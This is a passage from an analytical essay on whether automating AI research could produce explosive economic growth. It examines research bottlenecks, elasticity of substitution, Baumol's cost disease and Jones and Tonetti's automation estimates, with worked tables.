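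The central estimates are close: about 1 in Davidson and colleagues' model, 0.96 from Ho and Whitfill's company data and 1.07 in Tadepalli's. This agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be, because all three rely on similar evidence that AI software becomes roughly two and a half to three times as efficient each year while AI companies' research inputs grow at a similar pace. An error in either rate would move all the estimates together.

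Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough. They use an index of AI capabilities from Epoch AI, on which each additional point requires software that is about 15 percent more efficient. If r is 1, that takes about 15 percent more research effort. An AI system that is one point better must then make AI research at least 15 percent more productive to supply the extra effort needed for the next point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from AI engineers' reports of their own productivity that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since companies introduced coding agents.

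On that estimate, AI progress still depends on people adding chips and researchers, though Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the gain per point is rising. The estimate is very rough, because self-reported productivity is hard to interpret and outsiders don't know how much computing the companies devote to AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI companies' research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year and software is not improving that fast, r is below 1 and the loop is further from sustaining itself than the 9 percent suggests.

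## Bottlenecks inside research

A shortage of computing power for experiments holds back AI research, and other fields have their own shortages. A chemist needs reagents and a fume hood, a particle physicist needs accelerator time, and a drug developer needs animals and then patients. More thinking does not directly supply any of these. Benjamin Jones built a model for estimating how much such shortages matter in any field, from software design to cancer drugs.

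### Research as a list of tasks

Jones treats a research project as a list of tasks, such as framing the question, building apparatus, running the experiment and analysing the results. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do some. The machines include microscopes, centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible.

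The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it performs, how much it gets done per dollar on those tasks, and sigma, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Jones uses theta instead, where sigma = 1/(1 − theta). The main case, theta = −1, corresponds to sigma = 0.5.

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at every task they perform. Jones's formula then gives

maximum speed-up = (1 / (p × s))^(1/(1 − σ))

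where s is the share of research spending that now goes to people, and p is the fraction of their current tasks that people keep. American and OECD figures put s at about two thirds. At a sigma of 0.5, the maximum speed-up is therefore (1.5/p)².

If people keep all their tasks, p is 1 and progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. Machine tasks now cost nothing, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people and hire 1.5 times as many. Machine tasks also no longer delay the project, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5.

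Even 2.25 is a high estimate, because much of the non-labor spending goes to buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI covers only half of the current machine tasks, making it infinitely capable would speed up progress by a factor of 1.44. Across the whole economy, that would raise technology growth from 1 percent to 1.44 percent a year.

AI can achieve much more by taking over tasks that people do now:

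| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 9 | 27 |
| 90% | 37 | 225 | 3,400 |
| Share needed for a tenfold speed-up | 73% | 53% | 30% |

At a sigma of 0.5, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI takes over about half of human research tasks. Just past that point, AI would need almost unlimited ability, but the requirement falls quickly as it takes over more tasks. Jones assumes that machines already perform half of all research tasks. In that case, machines would have to become about 120 times as productive as they are today if AI took over 60 percent of human tasks, 11 times if it took over 80 percent, and 4.4 times if it took over all of them.

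Amodei's country of geniuses in a data centre would therefore fall short of the tenfold threshold in any field where people have to do more than half of their current research tasks away from a computer. Full automation by machines no better than today's would also fall short, with a 2.25-fold speed-up.

These figures apply to a laboratory that can hire as many people as it can afford at current wages. If every laboratory tried to hire at once, they would find few extra researchers. If the total number of researchers is fixed, and those whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks, the ceilings fall by a third, from 4 to 2.7 and from 225 to 150. A tenfold speed-up then requires AI to take over 61 percent of human tasks.

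The speed-up also fades as ideas get harder to find. With r at 0.32, a fourfold rise in research effort eventually makes technology 1.6 times as advanced as it would have been, and a 225-fold rise makes it 5.7 times as advanced. Jones adds that slow-moving industries would drag down the average again in the wider economy.

### How well research tasks replace one another

The most direct evidence for a sigma near 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately. Jones reports that sigma appeared to be below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. When sigma is 0.5, inputs combine as a harmonic average, which stays close to the weakest input.

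However, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated sigma from differences between researchers, not between machines. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines, but the two cases could easily differ. A weak colleague may introduce errors that spoil everyone else's work, while a slow machine may only cause delay. Researchers can also redesign a project around a tool that has become a thousand times cheaper, for example by replacing some physical tests with calculations. Sigma for machines could therefore be higher than 0.5 over a decade or more.

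Jones also cites Amdahl's law, a computer science rule for how much faster a system becomes when engineers speed up one part of it. The law is also a harmonic average. If a part that takes half of a program's running time becomes instantaneous, the program runs only twice as fast. Research follows the same rule when each step can start only after the previous one ends.

The history of research tools offers a rougher test of whether bottlenecks limit research. As Jones pointed out in the talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026), statistical software can analyse a million observations in seconds, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Yet economics does not seem to advance ten times as fast as it did before. Telescopes and microscopes far surpass the human eye, but astronomers still struggle to explain dark matter, and many diseases still have no cure. Epoch AI similarly argues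 that programming libraries and labour-saving laboratory equipment brought only modest gains.

These examples suggest that sigma is below 1. If it were 1, a millionfold improvement in tasks that take a tenth of research spending would make progress four times as fast. If it were 0.5, the same improvement would make progress at most 23 percent faster, which seems closer to what happened in economics.

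But research problems may have gotten harder while the tools got better. Statistical software may have made economists far more productive and let them tackle questions that nobody could have tackled before. Jones also concedes that the rate of progress in economics is hard to measure. The historical record is therefore too vague to distinguish a sigma of 0.3 from one of 0.7, although the difference greatly changes the results in the table above.

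New tools can also create new work for people. Bronwyn Hall, who wrote a comment on Jones's paper, looked at particle physics, where computers transformed some of the most important tasks but people still do a high share of the important work. So even if AI automated half of the tasks people do now, people could still do more than half of the tasks in the future.

Strong bottlenecks also make AI test scores misleading. A score of 98 percent is excellent on an exam, which averages across questions. But if a project has 100 steps that all have to be right, and AI gets each one right 98 percent of the time, the project succeeds only 13 percent of the time unless someone catches the errors. Checking then becomes a research task of its own, which people may have to do.

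### How much of a scientist's work AI could take over

The share of tasks AI can do matters most in Jones's model, and estimates of it are crude. Epoch AI guesses that abstract reasoning alone is enough for 6 of a medical scientist's 14 tasks, which would put the share at 43 percent. If every task counts equally and sigma is 0.5, infinitely able AI could then make medical research at most about 7 times as fast.

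A few different judgements would change that figure a lot:

| How to count the tasks | Share AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's labels | 6 of 14 | 6.9 |
| AI can also plan studies and develop research methods | 8 of 14 | 12 |
| Epoch AI's labels, but leaving out teaching and two kinds of advising | 3 of 11 | 4.3 |

The second row is plausible because planning studies and developing methods are largely intellectual work, even though Epoch AI thought they needed more than reasoning. The third row is plausible because teaching students and advising doctors are part of a medical scientist's job but are hardly research. So reasonable people could put the same job on either side of the tenfold threshold.

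Epoch AI also used the language model GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that also need complex computer use, and those that need someone to be physically present. Much of the work fell outside the first group. But AI in a data centre could do the tasks in the second group if it could operate software reliably over long projects, so physical presence is the more lasting obstacle.

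The occupational survey behind these labels was not designed for this purpose. In _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), Epoch AI itself calls the survey's task descriptions far too broad for tracking the automation of AI research. One task the survey lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than sixty narrower tasks for AI research and rated from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each one, though it describes those ratings as quite subjective too.

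Jones suggests measuring the share directly, by testing AI on the individual steps of real research. One such test, PaperBench, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 steps that examiners can grade separately. In 2025, the best AI system completed 21 percent of the work. AI has improved greatly since then, so the method is more useful than that score. A similar test for medicine would need a laboratory.

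### Mathematics and the laboratory

By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Research in these fields is nearly all thinking, so AI can take over almost every task. Jones's model allows for enormous speed-ups in such fields, while drug development and particle physics might gain only modestly.

Testing a solution in mathematics also takes little effort, so AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. Zitnik notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) likewise attributes AI's slower gains in biology to the need for laboratory work.

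Protein design shows what happens when AI does the thinking but laboratories still have to do the testing. General-purpose models can now design new proteins through reasoning and code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026. The usual first test is whether a protein binds to its target, as many drugs must. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the results from two rounds of laboratory tests with a protein company:

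| What the AI designed | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New versions of fragments from five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The AI did well at modifying molecules that already worked, but nine out of ten of its new designs failed, even though specialised models had supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened out the less promising candidates. Nobody could tell which of the remaining 322 would work without making and testing them.

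RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had a success rate of 19 percent in its original paper, though the comparison is rough if the targets differed in difficulty. OpenAI's newest internal model also beats RFdiffusion on a computer-scored design test, by 43.7 to 27.8 percent, but laboratory experiments have not yet confirmed this advantage. The designs are likely to keep improving, which would reduce the number of failed tests, but each successful design would still need a test to show that it works.

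Robots could take over some laboratory work. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have updated a robot scientist called Eve with language models and automated reasoning. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), the system generates hypotheses about baker's yeast, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and updates its stored knowledge. Chalmers still describes this combination of AI reasoning and physical experiments as unusual.

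A team at the University of Toronto is using AI to help set up the laboratory itself. According to 新浪网's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026), the AI built a digital model of the laboratory and then completed a real chemistry experiment. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes other automated laboratories that run around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, but that people still have to repair.

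These systems weaken the assumption that laboratory work must stay with people. If automating research includes having robots run the experiments, most of the human tasks in Jones's model could eventually disappear. The experiments would still take time and equipment. A robot working 168 hours a week can run about four times as many experiments at the same bench as a person working 40, but the yeast in each experiment grows no faster. People would also have to build the robots, because the research-alone case does not automate manufacturing.

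### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that better planning, simulations and existing data can replace many experiments. If they are right, being smarter could help a great deal with research that depends on experiments.

This challenges the assumption in Jones's model that people become no more productive at their remaining tasks. Suppose AI takes over a quarter of human research tasks and also plans the remaining experiments so well that researchers learn 2.5 times as much from each one. The maximum speed-up then rises from 4 times to 10 times. A moderate improvement in the choice of experiments could therefore make up for a large shortfall in automation.

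The protein tests give an idea of how large such a saving could be. OpenAI needed about nine tests for each new small protein that bound to its target, and perfect foresight would reduce that to one. But binding is an early step in developing a drug. Researchers must then test whether the molecule is strong and safe enough in cells, animals and people, and good planning cannot remove the need for those tests.

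Simulation can sometimes save much more experimental work. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that finding these by experiment would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years, and they expect simulations to replace many experiments in biochemistry, materials science, robotics and even the social sciences. Jones uses AlphaFold to argue the opposite, because knowing a protein's shape has not made drug discovery ten times as fast. Both are right about AlphaFold, since it almost eliminated one kind of experiment but drug developers still depend on many others.

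AlphaFold also learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over decades. Few other fields have such a large and consistent set of results to learn from. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says that computer-only tests of protein models are "often of limited value", because it is unclear whether better scores lead to better results in the real world. OpenAI would benefit if such tests were enough, which makes its caution somewhat more credible.

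AI could find patterns in old experiments that people missed, especially ones that connect distant fields. But it cannot use old data to answer a question if nobody measured the relevant thing. A system that learns to choose better experiments also needs results to learn from, and Zitnik describes the feedback in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give general relativity as an example of how far thinking can go with little new data. Einstein developed the theory mainly through mathematics and thought experiments, but astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to test its prediction about how the sun bends starlight. AI might produce many theories of that quality, and testing some of them would require similarly rare or expensive observations.

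The size of these savings depends on how a project spends its time. Suppose a new battery takes ten years to develop: two years of thinking, four years of experiments that lead nowhere, and four years of tests that any good design would have to pass. Instant thinking would cut the project to eight years. If AI also avoided every failed experiment, the project would take four years, making it 2.5 times as fast. Progress could still rise tenfold if laboratories ran four times as many projects side by side, but people would have to build and equip those laboratories.

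## Cost disease in the wider economy

Even if laboratories had all the equipment they needed and every battery project ran ten times as fast, households would still spend most of their money on other things, such as rent, meals, schooling and hospital care. Research might do much less for those. This uneven progress slows growth in the whole economy, because spending shifts towards whatever improves least.

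### How slow activities take over spending

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), Baumol described what economists call cost disease. He divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour keeps rising, and a stagnant one, where it hardly changes. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, just as it did two centuries ago, while a car factory needs fewer hours per car every year. As factory wages rise with productivity, musicians' pay has to rise too to keep them from leaving, so concerts become more expensive relative to cars. If people keep buying the two sectors' output in the same proportions, more and more of the workforce ends up in the stagnant sector, and overall growth falls towards that sector's rate.

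A worked example shows how fast it can act. Households spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on care. Productivity in both has been growing by 1 percent a year. Automated research then raises the rate in manufacturing to 20 percent (compounded continuously), while care stays at 1 percent. The elasticity of substitution between them, sigma, is 0.5. Overall growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending:

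| Years | Share of spending on manufactured goods | Overall growth per year | Output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% | 1 |
| 10 | 28% | 6.3% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 13% | 3.5% | 3.7 |
| 30 | 5% | 2.0% | 4.8 |
| 50 | 1% | 1.2% | 6.5 |

After thirty years, the price of manufactured goods relative to care has fallen to about a 300th of its starting level. People buy about 17 times as many goods relative to care, but spend only 5 percent of their money on them. Further progress in manufacturing then adds almost nothing to overall growth. Output still rises nearly fivefold, so nobody is worse off, but growth stays above the tenfold threshold for only about a year.

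*Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2008) tested Baumol's predictions on American industries between 1948 and 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices and falling relative output. Buyers shifted away from what had become expensive, but not enough to keep overall growth from slowing as the stagnant industries took up more of the economy. Outside manufacturing, industries with faster productivity growth also tended to add jobs more slowly.

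These results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size under automated research, because no large part of the economy improved by 20 percent a year for decades in the period Nordhaus studied. Statisticians also struggle to measure services. If a hospital saves more patients with the same staff and the statistics don't capture the improvement, productivity in health care is growing faster than measured.

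Computers are a closer precedent, because they did improve that fast. According to Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen sharply as it became cheaper. The figures probably miss most of the recent boom in data centres, which may have pushed the share up again.

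Cost disease is milder when firms, rather than households, buy the slow service, a case that *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* examines. Suppose a bakery gets 3 percent more bread each year from the same inputs, which include accounting, and accountants become 1 percent more productive each year. If accounting makes up a tenth of the bakery's costs, bread production improves by 3.1 percent a year. If it makes up half, the figure is 3.5 percent, because the accountants' progress adds to the bakery's own. Growth can therefore speed up even as the slow sector expands. But this requires the bakery to keep improving at 3 percent however much it depends on accountants. It also applies less to care, schooling and restaurant meals, which mostly go straight to households.

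### What a better idea does for a worker

Cost disease would matter little if research could also make people much more productive in the slow activities. The simple growth models assume it can. In these models, output equals A × L, technology times the number of workers, so a 1 percent improvement in technology lets every worker produce 1 percent more, whatever the job, and this can continue forever.

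*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) describes a different way for output per worker to rise, applying Baumol's reasoning to tasks. Machines perform some tasks and people perform the rest. Because the tasks are poor substitutes for one another (sigma is below 1), growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Automation then has two opposing effects on the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. The share rises as machines take over more tasks, but it falls as machines become more plentiful, because whatever they produce gets cheaper and makes up a smaller share of spending. In one of the paper's examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the two effects balance, and the economy grows steadily. Machines end up doing almost everything, yet their owners receive only about a third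 of income, while workers earn two thirds for the few tasks that remain.

If ten workers share ten tasks, each task has one worker. Once machines take over five of the tasks, each remaining task has two. Output per worker rises because the same people concentrate on fewer tasks, even though nobody in this example gets better at any task. It would eventually stop rising if automation stopped.

Both accounts fit a century in which technology and output per worker rose together, but they imply very different effects from automating research alone. If technology makes all labour more productive, better ideas keep raising the number of batteries an electrician can install in a day, without limit. If ideas work mainly by moving tasks to machines, they make the batteries cheaper and longer-lasting, but each installation still takes an afternoon. In that case, relying on people for production blocks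 most of the gain, however good the research is.

The second account allows for some progress in human work. Better training or a simpler method can shorten an afternoon's wiring job. The important question is how much of past growth came from improvements like these.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure this for the United States in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* To find out how many tasks machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that had been essential throughout the period, and then to judge how far machines performed each one in different years.

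According to the answers, the automated share of tasks in private business as a whole rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. This means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

National statistics imply that the effective amount of labour behind each hour of work grew by about 2.3 percent a year. In the model, moving workers onto fewer tasks raises it by the automation rate divided by (1 − σ). With an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year and the preferred σ of 0.3, that is 1.7 / 0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year. This is slightly more than the total growth, so it leaves at most −0.1 percent a year for people getting better at given tasks and for every other source of productivity.

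This seems low partly because the statistics already count the gains from rising education separately. Jones and Tonetti also argue that, without a computer, a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than one from 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays.

For this calculation, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over first use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. Long division, for example, is slow for a person and trivial for a computer, while the reverse is true of walking across a cluttered room.

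They then imagine that machines kept improving at their actual pace after 1950, but that firms could use them only for tasks machines already did that year. Like manufacturing in the example above, these tasks become ever cheaper, and capital's share of income falls to almost nothing, whereas in reality it reached 42 percent. At least 87 percent of the growth in business TFP between 1950 and 2023 disappears.

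This is close to a strict version of research alone, in which invention continues but firms cannot automate any more production. But the loss builds up slowly. When Jones and Tonetti freeze automation in 1987 and follow single industries for thirty years, the loss is 57 percent of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50 percent in retail and software, and only 20 percent in computers. Up to 9 of the 12.8 percentage points of yearly TFP growth in computers came from sources other than the machines' advantage over people, such as better products. Research can therefore raise productivity a great deal without further automation of tasks, at least where the product can improve as much as computer chips have.

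The 87 percent also depends on two uncertain numbers:

| Assumption | Upper limit on growth from people and other sources | Machines' yearly advantage over people, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma of 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| Sigma of 0.3 (main case) | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Sigma of 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| Sigma of 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1% | 0.1 points | no figure given |

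A loss of 134 percent means productivity would have fallen. The last row weakens the argument most. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, improvements in people and other sources could explain nearly all of the 1.2 percent yearly growth in TFP, as in the A × L model. Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic".

The 87 percent figure may be too high, because the study's instructions allow only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today. They leave out work that people have taken on since then, such as repairing computers or checking a website's security. Counting that work would make the shift towards machines look slower. The study makes it plausible that research worked largely through machines, but the 87 percent figure is too uncertain to base a forecast on.

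### The most that better machines could add

Jones and Tonetti also give a formula for the gain when machines become infinitely productive at part of the economy's work. If that part takes a share s of spending, and the output of everything else stays the same, total output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When sigma is below 1, each kind of work limits output in proportion to its share of spending. Infinite productivity removes the limit from one part and leaves the others in place. Their examples are software, at about 2 percent of GDP, and all work that someone could do remotely on a computer, which they put at about a third. The table adds every task that machines already perform, using capital's 42 percent share of business income:

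| What becomes infinitely productive | s | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All tasks that machines already do | 42% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 5.1 times |

These estimates of the gains are too low if workers can change jobs. People freed from cognitive work could move to other work, and the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ). With σ = 0.5, automating all cognitive work would then yield a 2.25-fold gain instead of a 1.5-fold one.

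The formula describes work whose results people use up as they produce it, such as haircuts, so it fits research poorly. R&D takes about 3 percent of the economy, and by the formula, infinitely productive research would make everyone only 3 percent richer at a sigma of 0.5. But research results accumulate. A battery design from this year is still in use next year, when researchers add another one to it. Research also improves other activities, so its share of spending is a poor guide to how much it can change the economy. Under the standard model of ideas, a lasting tenfold rise in research effort eventually makes output per worker about 3.4 times as high.

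Benjamin Jones applies similar mathematics to laboratories and derives a limit on the speed of progress, which is the appropriate use of the mathematics. A laboratory that works four times as fast adds four years' worth of designs every year, and the designs accumulate.

If ideas improve only machines, and only at tasks that machines already do, no amount of research could raise output by more than about 30 percent at a sigma of 0.3, or 70 percent at a sigma of 0.5 (last row of the table). Any further gain would have to come from making people better at their own tasks or from making those tasks unnecessary.

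### Averaging down twice

An economy-wide surge in growth must overcome bottlenecks at two levels, which Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Within each field, progress depends on the research tasks that AI cannot speed up. Each field also improves only one thing, such as solar cells or a cancer drug, and overall growth depends most on the fields that advance slowly.

The two effects compound. Suppose infinitely capable AI takes over three quarters of human researchers' current tasks in half the economy, and one quarter in the other half. Under Jones's formula for laboratories, with a sigma of 0.5, progress could become up to 36 times as fast in the first half and 4 times as fast in the second. If productivity had been growing by 1 percent a year everywhere, it would then grow by up to 36 percent a year in the first half and 4 percent in the second. Overall growth would start at up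 to 20 percent. If sigma between the two halves were also 0.5, growth would fall to about 9 percent after ten years and 5 percent after twenty, and then approach 4 percent. All these figures would be lower if ideas became harder to find.

Jones adds that health works similarly. A person needs a working heart, brain, lungs and kidneys, so curing every cancer would extend life only until something else failed. A tenfold acceleration in lifespans would require rapid progress against many diseases at once.

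This argument implies that the average speed-up across all research is less informative than the speed-up in housing, care, education and other large areas of spending where progress has been slow. But Jones does not estimate the size of the second bottleneck. Its strength need not match the first's, because the elasticity of substitution (sigma) between a hypothesis and an experiment can be very different from that between a television and a restaurant meal.

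### How fast growth rises when machines can also produce

Jones and Tonetti go on to simulate the future, letting machines take over tasks in production and research together. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and a richer economy pays for more research. In the main simulation, machines keep improving at the pace they have shown across American business:

| | Machines improve as in all business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
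|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome | Income 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks stay human |

In the first column's scenario, growth eventually reaches about 19 percent a year if the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero. The economy approaches that rate so slowly that it has little effect on incomes by 2060. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, long-run growth instead falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. However, the two paths look almost the same for the next 75 years.

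The second column starts at twice the actual US growth rate, so it describes an extreme case. Even then, the explosion takes about 40 years, because the last human tasks hold back output until machines take them over. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of bottlenecks, which delays the large gains.

The figures above come from the March version, and the estimates are still changing. In the January 2026 version, income in 2060 was 19 percent above trend in the baseline simulation, and freezing automation in 1950 removed essentially all later TFP growth. Charles Jones's slides for a May talk showed growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the computer scenario.

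Neither simulation isolates the effect of automating research, because machines also take over production in both. But that effect can be calculated from the settings of the same model. Each doubling of the stock of ideas makes machines about 17 times as productive at a given task, but people only 1.4 times as productive. Ideas grow by 1 percent a year at the start, which produces the 0.5 percent annual improvement in people's productivity.

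If automated research made ideas grow ten times as fast and people kept all their present production tasks, growth in output per person would eventually settle at 5 percent a year. That is much faster than today's 2 percent, but reaching 20 percent would require ideas to grow forty times as fast. The 5 percent may also be too high. It is ten times a 0.5 percent rate that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection, and their historical estimate for people and other sources together is about zero.

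### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) largely attributes the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to these bottlenecks, which economists treat as a serious constraint and AI researchers mostly do not. There are several arguments that the constraint is weaker than it looks.

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, while machines' share of income holds steady, automation's contribution to growth equals the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, divided by (1 − σ). If σ is 0.3, growth of 20 percent requires machines to take over about 14 percent of those tasks every year, eight times the historical rate.

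That pace cannot last if people must always do some tasks. People still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, and machines would reduce that share to 3 percent in about 13 years. Output would be about 14 times as high by then. If machines could never do the last 3 percent, this source of growth would end there. A permanent bottleneck therefore allows a decade or so of very fast growth but rules out a growth explosion.

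In the research-alone case, people still do all the production tasks, so fast automation can remove bottlenecks in laboratories but not in kitchens, hospitals and building sites. Explosive growth is still possible under Davidson and colleagues' condition, even without any automated production, because technology in their model raises the output of human workers without limit. If that premise is doubtful, the speed of automation is no reason to expect explosive growth.

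### New products that remove old tasks

Research can also eliminate a human task without automating it. Jones and Tonetti list work that people may still have to do for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. A drug that prevented dementia would make the first task unnecessary. A battery that lasted thirty years would need a third as many installations as one that lasted ten, and a battery that a household could plug in would need no electrician.

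New products can also make substitution easier. Performing Baumol's quintet still takes two and a half hours of labour, but recordings let millions of people hear it nearly free. If automated research produced many substitutes of this kind, people could avoid activities with slow productivity growth instead of paying more and more for them.

Jones and Tonetti allow for this only in part. Their list of tasks is fixed, and a new method counts as a better way to do an old task, as when a tractor replaces an ox and plough. They point out that inventing tasks could even lower output when every task is essential, because each new task is another possible bottleneck. A version they tried with new kinds of goods gave many of the same predictions.

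The historical evidence is mixed. Although drugs and recordings spread throughout the twentieth century, Nordhaus found that stagnant industries still slowed overall growth. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, inventions that save human labour without a machine should raise the part of productivity due to people and other sources, which they estimate at about zero. But human researchers never had a strong reason to focus on eliminating human tasks. If those tasks became the main obstacle to growth, eliminating them would bring enormous rewards, and AI researchers could concentrate on doing so.

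### Whether sigma stays the same

Much also depends on whether sigma stays fixed as prices change. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One review of many such studies finds an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because firms in the studies could also change which tasks they gave to machines, a response their sigma excludes.

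Such studies mostly observe moderate changes in prices. In the example of manufacturing and care, relative prices change by a factor of 300 within thirty years, and nobody knows how people would respond to that. A somewhat higher sigma would change the result a great deal:

| Sigma between the two activities | Growth at the start | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.5% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
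| 0.5 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 10.5% | 8.7% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 1.2 | 10.5% | 12.3% | 15.4% |

Sigma may be higher over longer periods because businesses have more time to adapt. A restaurant cannot do much about a shortage of cooks this month, but over twenty years it can change its menu, its kitchen and the way it serves customers. Rising incomes work in the opposite direction, because people who already own plenty of goods may spend extra money on care, education and personal service. That would move spending towards slow activities even if prices did not change. The falling share of income going to computers suggests that sigma stayed below 1 for that input through several decades of very large price changes, but one input is a narrow basis for a claim about the whole economy.

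Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that sigma hardly matters once the remaining bottlenecks are no longer human labour. The essay predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Limits such as energy would remain, but human labour would no longer hold back production. Growth can also explode in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines do everything, so the disagreement is mostly about when that will happen. An economy with robots that cook, nurse and rewire buildings has automated more than research, so the prediction is not a reason to expect 30 percent growth while people still do that work.

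## From invention to use

If only research and development is automated, people still carry out four steps between an invention and its ordinary use. Firms decide whether to adopt it, managers reorganise work around it, regulators approve it, and workers build and install it. Some inventions reduce this work. A plug-in battery, for example, would not need an electrician to install it, but people would still have to approve it, manufacture it and decide to buy it. Any of these steps can delay growth, so that improvements arrive some years late but at the same pace. A step can also cap growth by limiting how fast the economy can absorb improvements, no matter how many are invented.

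### Delays and caps

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, offer a simple model that makes the difference exact. The frontier, T, is the best technology that people know how to make. Technology in use, A, is what firms and households actually have. Each year, users close a fixed fraction φ of the gap between the two, so

growth of technology in use = φ × (T/A − 1)

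Suppose electricians replace a random tenth of the country's batteries each year, always with the newest design. The average battery then closes a tenth of its gap to the newest one every year, so φ is 10 percent. If the frontier grows by 2 percent a year, the newest battery eventually stays 1.2 times as good as the average one. If frontier growth rises to 20 percent, this ratio increases, and each replacement brings a bigger improvement. Once the newest battery is 3 times as good as the average, the average also improves by 20 percent a year, so the ratio stops rising.

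The same electricians, doing the same number of installations, can therefore deliver any rate of improvement. Growth stalls only if the capacity to absorb improvements is itself limited. The table shows what happens after frontier growth jumps from 2 to 20 percent, with and without a rule that technology in use can never improve by more than 5 percent a year:

| Years after the jump | Growth in use | Frontier relative to use | Growth in use, capped | Frontier relative to use, capped |
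|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.2 | 2% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 2.2 | 5% | 2.6 |
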